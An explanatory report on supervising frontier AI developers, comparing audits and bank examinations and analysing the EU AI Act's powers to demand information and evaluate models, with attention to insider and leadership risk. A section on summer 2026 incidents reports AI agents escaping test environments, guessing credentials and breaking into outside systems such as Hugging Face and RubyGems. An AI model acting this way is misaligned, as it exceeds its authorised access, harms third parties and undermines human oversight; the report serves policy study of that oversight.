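# Government Supervision of Frontier AI Developers and Its Reach into Insider and Leadership Risk

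## What it means to supervise an AI developer

Supervision is continuing oversight of a company by a public authority that decides what to examine and can act on what it finds. Banks and nuclear power stations have been supervised for decades, but supervision is newer for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind long tested their own models, wrote their own safety frameworks (policies on how they assess and limit severe risks) and decided when to use outside testers and which ones to choose. Since 2023, governments have begun to check the developers. The European Union's AI Act lets officials demand information and evaluate models, while institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States test models by agreement. California, followed by New York and Illinois, requires developers to report. Under a White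 House accord of September 2026, companies have also agreed to hire outside auditors.

Supervising an AI developer covers more than supervising its models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large developers as organisations rather than particular models or uses. One reason is that officials learn little from pre-release tests about internal use, meaning what people inside the company do with a model, including before the public gets it. Officials also can't learn from these tests who holds the administrator passwords or who can overrule the safety staff.

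### Attestation, audit and examination

The terms "attestation", "audit" and "examination" overlap in ordinary speech. An attestation is a report by an outside professional, hired by management, on claims that management chose to make. An audit is broader. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party checks whether stated information is accurate, whether a company meets applicable standards, or both. Someone other than management has often written the standard, though management may still choose and pay the auditor. An examination is a review whose scope the supervisor sets.

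Accountants use "examination" for attestation work too, so the word alone doesn't identify the kind of review. It is more useful to ask who sets the scope (the systems, people, records and questions covered), what the reviewer may see, who receives the findings, and what can happen as a result.

| | Attestation | Audit against a standard | Examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | Management, through the claims it makes | The standard fixes the criteria; company and auditor agree which operations to cover | The supervisor |
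| What the reviewer may see | Whatever bears on the claims and the contract allows | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the law opens, which can mean any record and any employee |
| Who receives the findings | Management, which can pass them to customers | The company, which can publish the result | The supervisor and the company's board |
| What can follow | A critical opinion, perhaps lost customers | No certificate | Orders, fines, sometimes removal of officials |

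### A security report and a bank examination

SOC 2, a report format from the American accountants' professional body, the AICPA, is a standard way for technology companies to reassure business customers about security. The AICPA's *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023) contains management's assertion, a description of the system, the auditor's report, and the tests of controls with their results. Management is responsible for the description, although the audit firm Linford & Co notes that the auditor often drafts it for the client to review. In ANS's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), the accountants report on the technology company's description of its own system and on the design and operation of its security controls over twelve months. arc42's *SOC 2*, a reference page for software architects, explains that companies share such reports with customers and prospects,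 but no public authority needs to see them.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The standard requires a company to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions and respond when problems emerge. Private certification bodies audit the companies. Other large companies, including Google and Microsoft, have certified parts of their AI operations, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). The certificate confirms that a company has a process for managing risk, but it does not guarantee that nobody can misuse a model such as Anthropic's Claude.

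The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, conducts a full-scope, on-site examination of each bank every 12 or 18 months, and its teams work full time at the largest banks. By law, examiners have "prompt and unrestricted access" to officers, directors and employees and to records of any type, according to the OCC's handbook for examiners, *Bank Supervision Process* (2018). The handbook also states that banks should not use messaging technology in ways that limit examiners' access, such as by permanently deleting internal messages.

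The findings go to the bank's board in a confidential report, which remains the OCC's property. The directors, or a committee on their behalf, sign to confirm that they have read it, and anyone who discloses it without permission risks criminal penalties. The report carries a notice that it is not an audit and that the directors must still arrange proper audits of their own.

When examiners find a deficient practice, they record it as a "matter requiring attention", with its cause, its likely consequence and the correction they expect. If the bank fails to correct it, the OCC can take formal enforcement action and impose fines. It can act against the bank and against individuals, including directors, officers, employees and controlling stockholders other than holding companies. Congress gave the federal banking agencies the power to remove bank officials in 1966 (Tarullo, 2026, *Is Bank Supervision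 Fit for Purpose?*). Before such intermediate remedies existed, the agencies relied on threats like closing a bank or ending its deposit insurance, which were often too drastic to carry out. An AI supervisor that could only shut a developer down would have the same problem.

Britain has an arrangement in between. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order a review of a firm by a "skilled person", who may be an accountant, a lawyer or a technical specialist. The FCA always sets the scope, and the firm always pays. The FCA used the power 31 times in 2025/26, and the firm appointed the reviewer in 26 of those cases, according to the FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26*. The 19 reviews that finished that year cost an average of £2.5 million each.

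The FCA's *SUP 5 Reports by skilled persons* requires the authority to nominate or approve any reviewer whom a firm appoints. The firm's contract with the reviewer must waive any duty of confidentiality that would keep relevant information from the FCA. It must also require the reviewer to tell the FCA about suspected breaches that could matter to the FCA's decisions. So a company can pay for a review, and even propose the reviewer, without controlling the questions or who receives the answers. Payment still gives the company some influence, and it can normally comment on the report before the FCA receives it.

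### Insider risk and leadership risk

Insider risk is the risk that someone with authorised access misuses it. At a frontier developer, the people with such access are mainly employees, contractors and administrators. An engineer might copy the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with that copy would have the model. An administrator might switch off the logs and use an unreleased model for a private project.

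Leadership risk is the risk that the people who control the company misuse its models or disable its safeguards. For example, a chief executive might order staff to build a version of the model that never refuses a request and reserve it for a few people.

Commissioned assurance has a fair chance against the first of these. Management usually wants to catch a thief, so it has reason to give the auditor the access logs and the list of administrators. If the auditor reports that too many people can copy the weights, management will probably want to fix the problem, provided the cost and delay are acceptable.

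When an audit covers leadership risk, the person who may be the threat also hires the auditor. The chief executive's staff choose the audit firm, negotiate the scope, decide which systems to open and see the draft report. Even an honest auditor who carefully examines every system on the list may never learn of one that management left off.

Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information. They propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Their proposals for making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit include disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors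 and developers, and new ways of paying for audits.

Financial supervisors assess the people who run or control a firm as well as the firm itself. The OCC's *Examinations*, an older overview for the public, lists the competence of bank management among the main areas of a full examination. The FCA cites concern about the person or company that controls a firm as one possible reason for a section 166 review. It also considers whether possible misconduct makes it inappropriate to let the firm investigate itself.

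Public examiners can still be fooled. The OCC's reports rely partly on statements by directors and officers that the examiner presumes to be correct. Bennett, in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that finance workers barred from discussing business on private messaging services can still talk privately in person. Supervisors also depend on the company to sort the material they read, because there is far too much for them to go through alone.

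### The case for the bank model, and the reply

Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* makes the fullest argument for supervising AI developers as governments supervise banks. Supervisors could read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview staff, and would have discretion over how to act on what they learned. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Officials could begin with regular reports and help good practice spread between companies. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Wills's main reason is that AI is changing quickly and unpredictably, so rigid rules would soon be out of date, whereas supervisors can learn as they go and find out about new capabilities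 and internal uses before the public does. His longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that supervision is justified only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal outweighs the dangers of official discretion, and supervision could actually work. Bennett adds that there are few companies to supervise, counting three to six American companies at the AI frontier. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, and the same ratio would mean 45 to 120 supervisors for AI.

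Critics reply that AI lacks settled standards and trained examiners. A bank examiner can start from rules on capital and liquidity, and a nuclear inspector from an agreed estimate of how often a reactor core might suffer damage, but there is no accepted measure of how safe a frontier model is. Bennett agrees and thinks this strengthens the case for flexible supervision over fixed rules. That may well be right, but examiners would still have no agreed standard for judging a model's safety.

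Tarullo gives some reason to worry about that. Congress never specified how safe supervisors should make banks. When Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank failed in the spring of 2023, almost everyone put much of the blame on supervision, but they did not agree on a remedy. Tarullo suspects that bank supervision in its present form is prone to periodic, significant failures even when the officials in charge believe in it. Federal bank supervision dates from 1863, so inexperience can hardly explain these failures.

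The shortage of people is just as much of a problem. Wills acknowledges that industry can pay far more than government, and that supervisors may grow too deferential to the companies they oversee. In *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues wrote that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, even though it has had a frontier AI law for a year.

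Other designs would draw more on private expertise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes private certifiers, authorised and overseen by government. Developers that opted in would gain protection from tort liability when customers misuse their models. Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors answer to an "auditor of auditors" whose standards need government approval. An opt-in scheme is weak against leadership risk because a developer's leaders decide whether to opt in.

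The lack of standards also matters less for some questions than for others. Nobody can yet grade a model's safety the way a supervisor grades a bank's capital. But it is more ordinary to ask who can copy the weights, who can switch off the logs and whether the records are complete. Bank examiners already look at similar things when they review a bank's computer systems.

### Main steps, November 2023 to December 2026

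- **November 2023:** Governments and AI companies meet at Bletchley Park, and Britain announces its AI Safety Institute.
- **May 2024:** Sixteen companies promise at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks.
- **1 August 2024:** The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- **29 August 2024:** The US AI Safety Institute announces testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- **July 2025:** The European Commission publishes the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.
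- **2 August 2025:** The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- **September 2025:** California enacts its frontier AI law, SB 53.
- **December 2025:** New York's governor signs the RAISE Act.
- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission's powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models begin.
- **29 September 2026:** President Trump and AI companies sign the White House accord.
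- **3 December 2026:** Reuters reports that six companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

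## The European power to demand information

Since 2 August 2026, Article 91 of the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to compel AI developers to hand over documents and answer questions. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises companies that place general-purpose AI models on the market ("providers" in the Act), uses this power on the Commission's behalf. Officials choose the questions, so a request under Article 91 is more like a bank examination than an audit that a company orders for itself. But the process takes place on paper, and the company writes the answers.

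### Which models count

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That definition is hard to apply to a particular model, so the Commission also uses a threshold for training compute. In an announcement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, it classed models as general-purpose if they can generate language and took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, to train.

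Under the Act, a smaller group of models has "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and they could therefore do large-scale damage. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets well ahead, so the notice can fall due before training ends.

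Training compute is a crude measure of danger, and the Act allows for errors in both directions. A provider can argue that its model, though above the threshold, exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as the size of its training data and the number of its users. It can do this after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

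### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, which the AI Office can request, and must give companies that build on the model the information they need. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk.

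Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
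- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists among systemic risks cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights, models that escape human control, and incidents with chemical, biological, radioactive or nuclear material. The fourth duty bears most directly on insiders, because an employee who copies the model weights has defeated the company's security. No duty in either article specifically addresses what a chief executive may do with a model.

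These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

Member states and the Commission share enforcement of the AI Act, which Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls a hybrid model. For general-purpose models, however, Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers. A national authority that wants something from OpenAI about its duties as a model provider has to ask the Commission to act. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sees this as an advantage over Europe's data protection law, which relies on national authorities in 27 countries, some of which have been criticized for having too few resources and applying the law inconsistently. The drawback is that no national authority can step in if the Commission's AI Office lacks the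 staff or the will to act.

### What the AI Office receives without asking

Companies hand over their Article 53 documentation only when the AI Office asks for it. Those that have signed the Code of Practice send much more without being asked. The Code is voluntary and gives providers a way to show that they meet their duties. Its safety and security chapter is meant for models with systemic risk.

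A signatory first sends its complete, unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model has crossed the threshold, and at least two weeks before the model's release. The framework has to define tiers of risk, describe the safeguards the company will apply at each tier, and estimate when its models will reach the next one. It also names who in the company is responsible for what.

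In a Model Report, the company describes how it built one particular model, what the model can do and how people have used it so far, including any use in developing or overseeing other models. The company must justify its decision to go ahead, explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, how much safety margin is left, what conditions would invalidate that reasoning, and who took part in the decision. The report also contains the results of the company's evaluations, with random samples of testers' inputs and the model's responses, and any reports from independent outside evaluators. If no outsider evaluated the model, the company must explain why.

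A company must send the AI Office the report by the time the model reaches the market. If it is acting in good faith, it can take up to 15 business days longer, provided it sends an interim version with its justification. If something seriously undermines that justification, the company must revise the report. It must also send an update at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, unless, for example, the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

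Under this timing, a developer may use a new model internally for months before release without having to submit a Model Report. The AI Office can later read about how the company used the model, but by then any misuse would be long over.

Serious incidents have deadlines of their own. The clock starts when the company learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly.

| Harm in which the model was involved | First report due within |
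|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report can be short. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The five-day deadline would apply to an engineer's theft of model weights only if the company noticed the theft.

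Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is the most prominent company to have refused.

A company that refuses to sign must still comply with Articles 53 and 55 and show the Commission in some other way that it does. According to Christoph, signatories can expect more trust under the Commission's guidelines, while other companies can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. The Commission can also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. These are fairly mild incentives, since a company that would rather answer requests than write Model Reports can choose not to sign.

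### How a request works

The AI Office can ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for any additional information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. It may first hold a "structured dialogue", a formal conversation with the provider. The written request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines.

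The provider's legal representatives must supply the answer. Lawyers may send it for them, but the provider remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

The Scientific Panel can also prompt a request. A third of its members (20 experts) can authorise one through a rapporteur, and the Commission then decides whether to send it.

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap applies to breaches of the duties themselves, to failures to answer a request under Article 91, and to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the same 3% figure, but other commentators differ. Christoph gives a ceiling of 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million for companies that ignore a request, and a Reuters report in Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen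 says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026) gives 7%. Both percentages appear in Article 99, which covers different offences, with 1% for misleading national authorities and certification bodies and 7% for banned uses of AI.

Christoph calculates that a fine of 3% of turnover would come to more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for withholding information as for other violations. If the maximum for withholding information were much lower, a company with something serious to hide might find it cheaper to say nothing.

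Before the Commission can fine a company, it must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. An implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the procedure, including the company's access to the file and the limitation periods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The company can then challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

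### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. He describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

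The word "simple" probably comes from EU competition law, under which a company that receives a simple request can be fined for a misleading answer but not for staying silent. The Commission must issue a formal decision before it can fine a company for not answering. The AI Act doesn't make this distinction explicitly, but the Commission seems to be working in a similar way. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine for failing to respond.

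Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the questions to Euractiv that same week. The Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models and the buildings and machines that house them. "It is above all a matter of knowing how they mitigate the risks", she said, so that neither humans nor AI can steal the model. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after its release.

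The question about theft by humans is the one relevant to insider risk. The question about monitoring, at least as Virkkunen described it, covers a model only once the public has access to it, so it would not cover an employee's use of an unreleased model.

The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, when Virkkunen wrote that it was ready to take every step needed to make companies respect the law, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The regulatory news service MLex quoted a spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Reports differ on who got which questions. Reuters reported that the questions about safety and security went to more than 30 companies. Euractiv reported that those questions went only to some developers of the most advanced models, and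 that the questions to more than 30 companies concerned copyright. Euractiv's version is more likely, because it fits Mätzler's remark about additional questions and because few companies train models with systemic risk.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission hadn't sent the security questions to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them. She did not name the recipients, though she later confirmed to Reuters that they included Chinese companies.

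Before the power took effect, Christoph wondered whether the AI Office would use it routinely or only after something went wrong. The Office chose routine use, writing to more than 30 companies within a month. How it uses the answers will matter more. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who called the requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

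Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as the closest precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's duties taking effect. It issued its first fine under the law, €120 million against X, about two years later, in December 2025.

### The incidents of summer 2026

While the AI Office was preparing for its new role, several AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Soares, Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, after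 guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise.

OpenAI and Anthropic told EU officials about their cases, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). Both also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which recounts the original Euronews report, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 14 October, the day the Euronews report appeared, Virkkunen said in Dublin, without naming the companies, that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules and had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring.

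On 25 November, the European Commission confirmed in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about "recent loss-of-control incidents" and that the Scientific Panel had contributed questions. The panel had held a special meeting about such incidents on 9 October. The AI Office asked the two companies about all instances in which models breached containment, whether these affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and their safety and security practices.

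The word "all" is important because a company that reports incidents voluntarily chooses which ones to mention. Once the AI Office has asked for a complete list, leaving one out can lead to a fine.

The Office had reason to ask because, in May 2026, OpenAI models had escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language. According to Soares, the Commission later admitted that OpenAI had not filed the report that the AI Act required. So one of the Code's best-known signatories had failed to report despite the Code's deadlines, at a time when the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone.

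These incidents involved misbehaving models, and nobody has suggested that employees or executives ordered the break-ins. They still matter for insider and leadership risk because they happened inside the companies, before or apart from any public release. A private project by an administrator or chief executive would happen there too. If the AI Act doesn't cover a model during testing, it will have trouble covering such a project.

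### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and longest stage of building a model. Virkkunen likewise told Reuters in October that the law covers a model's entire lifecycle.

The text of the EU AI Act supports the view that its obligations apply before a model is released. Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The duty to notify the Commission can arise during training, which would be strange if the law did not apply to a model until its release. One of the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

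The other reading treats the Act as a law about products. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is built around concepts such as "placing on the market" and "putting into service". Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. A model that doesn't yet meet this definition can't be subject to the duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Lawyers quoted in the press have relied mainly on the Article 2 exemption.

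The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data. That describes a planned trial, and the agent's attack on Hugging Face was unplanned. On a literal reading, the escape was therefore an accident in a laboratory test and remains exempt.

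Under this reading, the Act would, oddly, apply to a company that carefully arranged a trial on real systems but not to one that lost control of its model. A court might well reject that reading, but none has yet ruled on it.

Whether the exemption applies may depend on which model escaped. Under the Commission's guidelines, everything a provider builds from the same large pre-training run counts as one model. If a company has already released one version, a test of the next version from that run doesn't come before the model's release, so the exemption doesn't apply.

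The Commission's case is weakest for a model that a company never intends to release. The recital it can rely on says that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for a product or service and do not affect people's rights, but the next sentence excludes models with systemic risk from this exemption. The recital therefore supports the Commission, but EU courts don't let a recital override a law's articles, and the articles repeatedly refer to placing models on the market. A developer in California that reserved its strongest model for its own staff and never offered it in Europe would have a serious argument that the AI Act doesn't apply to it.

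The dispute has less effect on the Commission's power to demand information. OpenAI and Anthropic are providers because both have models on the European market, so the Commission can ask how they assess risks and secure their systems. An escape during testing is evidence about both their risk assessment and their security. The dispute becomes harder to avoid if the Commission wants to fine a company for the escape itself, or to use Article 93 to demand changes to how the company tests.

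MLex reports that some lawmakers and legal experts want to amend the Act to settle the matter. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the powers are sufficient and that the AI Office needs political backing, resources and expertise to use them.

### How many people read the answers

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In a reply to the European Parliament earlier in the year, Virkkunen said the AI safety unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, out of more than 140 in the whole Office (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The research group Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

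Both figures for the unit are below 45 supervisors, the low end of the range that Bennett's banking comparison gave for three American companies. The unit also has more companies to cover. The 60 members of the Scientific Panel add expertise, but most have jobs at universities or elsewhere. Professor Alessandro Abate of Oxford has become the Office's lead scientific adviser.

A few dozen people can write good questions and read the answers closely, but checking whether the answers are true takes far more work, particularly when the records are in another company's systems on another continent. This difficulty is probably the main practical limit on Article 91 at present.

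### Scope, access, findings and consequences

The Commission decides what to request, but it can request only what it needs to judge compliance with the Act. Because Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity, the Commission can ask who can copy the model weights or switch off the logs. It would find it harder to justify a question about an executive's private use of a model that is not on the market.

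Under Article 91, officials see only what the company sends them. JURIST writes that they may also question company staff, but the article itself provides only for documents and information from the provider. By contrast, an OCC examiner can enter a bank and talk to any employee. An EU official who suspects that an answer is wrong can ask again or evaluate the model under Article 92, but otherwise depends on an employee using the whistleblower tool.

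The findings stay with the AI Office, which must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The Commission's November notice outlined the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic but did not include the answers. Article 91 does not require the Office to send its conclusions to the company's board, whereas the OCC sends its reports to a bank's board. If a developer's chief executive were the problem, the directors might never learn that officials were worried.

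Article 101 allows the Commission to impose fines, which can be large, on providers. It gives the Commission no power to fine or remove individuals, whereas American bank supervisors can do both. This limit hardly matters when an employee steals from the company, because the company has its own reasons to act. But a chief executive who hides a project from the Commission mainly risks the shareholders' money. The threat of a fine influences such an executive only through other people, such as the lawyer who has to send the answer and knows it is false.

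## The European power to evaluate a model

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose AI model and test it, or appoint outside experts to test it, so it doesn't have to rely on the company's written answers. If the results are bad enough, Article 93 lets the Commission require changes or take the model off the European market. Both powers began on 2 August 2026, along with the power to demand information.

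### Opening an evaluation

The European Commission's text of *Article 92* gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a general-purpose model. The Office may evaluate any such model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, without first requesting documents.

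The Office can evaluate a model for compliance only if the information it has gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. When OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about their models' break-ins, the Office found the documents insufficient, but that alone could not have justified a compliance evaluation because the Office had not yet used Article 91. It has since sent both companies formal requests, so a poor answer could now justify an evaluation.

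Before any evaluation, the Office must consult the AI Board, on which each member state has a representative. The Board cannot veto an evaluation.

The Scientific Panel can prompt an evaluation by issuing a "qualified alert". *Article 90* allows this when the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert has to describe the facts and the panel's reasons, and it may draw on information the panel gathered on its own initiative. An alert could therefore start from published research or, presumably, from something a worried employee told a panel member. The European Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, and it can open an evaluation without one.

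The Office may then hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing, safeguards and other procedures for reducing systemic risk. This can save time because officials learn what to ask for, but it also warns the provider that a request for access may be coming.

The request itself follows the same formal rules as a request for information, and it must also give the Commission's reasons.

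### What the evaluators can see

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the detailed rules. The Commission must issue a decision that specifies the technical means, tools and components it wants and the conditions of access. It can also set minimum standards for how fast the model responds and how many queries it can handle, so a company can't comply by offering an interface too slow for serious testing.

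The narrowest kind of access is an API, the interface through which other software sends questions to a model and receives its answers. An evaluator with only an API can observe what the model does but learns little about why. Under Article 2 of the Regulation, the Commission may go much further and ask for access to the source code, the model weights, and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. With the weights, testers could run the model themselves, or retrain it briefly to see how easily its safeguards can be removed.

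The Commission may also ask for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and can ask for more than that. This phrase is probably the most useful in the Regulation for insider risk. If a company claims in its safety framework that ordinary engineers can't copy the weights, an evaluator with an ordinary engineer's account could try to copy them. The evaluator could also check whether staff can use a version of the model without the public version's safeguards, and how many approvals they need to do so.

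The access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, and the provider has to open only the elements of the model that the evaluation needs. Within those limits, the provider must make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

The Commission may require the provider to turn off any logging that would record the Commission's own access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, the company could read the testers' questions and prepare the model for them, or work out which risk the officials were worried about. The power doesn't cover the company's logs of its own employees, which would be the evidence in a case of insider misuse.

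### Who does the testing

The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. It normally chooses experts through an open call, which it can use to build a standing list. It can also use public procurement, and it may appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly.

To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider any ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources that the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider the expert's earlier evaluations for the Commission, and the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and stay independent throughout their appointment.

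The Commission "shall take into account" these factors, so a recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an evaluator. An automatic ban might have left very few candidates. Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff. The Code of Practice makes independent evaluators harder to find, since it encourages developers to hire outside evaluators for their Model Reports. A specialist who tested a model for OpenAI in the spring has the right experience to test it for the Commission in the autumn, but the OpenAI contract casts doubt on their independence.

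The AI Office had already held a workshop on this problem and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

A provider can send the Commission reasoned objections to an expert. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the criteria, if changed circumstances put the expert's independence in serious doubt, or if the expert fails to keep secrets secure. The first ground sets a high bar for the company, and it seems right to require evidence, because otherwise a developer could delay an evaluation by objecting to one expert after another.

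### What the Commission can require afterwards

The European Commission's text of *Article 93* allows the Commission, where necessary and appropriate, to request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Article 53 and with Article 54, which covers the appointment of a representative in the EU;
- mitigation of a risk, where an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level;
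- restriction of the model's availability on the market, withdrawal or recall.

The article uses the word "request", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine.

Oddly, the list leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk, including cybersecurity. Under the text, the Commission would get a developer to reduce such a risk through mitigation measures, which it can seek only after an evaluation. Without an evaluation, the Commission can fine a company for weak security but has a less certain basis for telling it what to fix.

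The text sets no such precondition for restriction, withdrawal or recall, although these are the harshest measures. But EU law requires any measure to be proportionate, and it is hard to imagine the Commission withdrawing a major model without testing it first. Recall would do little about a model whose weights anyone can download, because copies are already in circulation.

Mitigation matters more than withdrawal for insider risk because a mitigation measure could in principle reduce the number of people who can copy the weights, while withdrawal would leave the model running inside the company.

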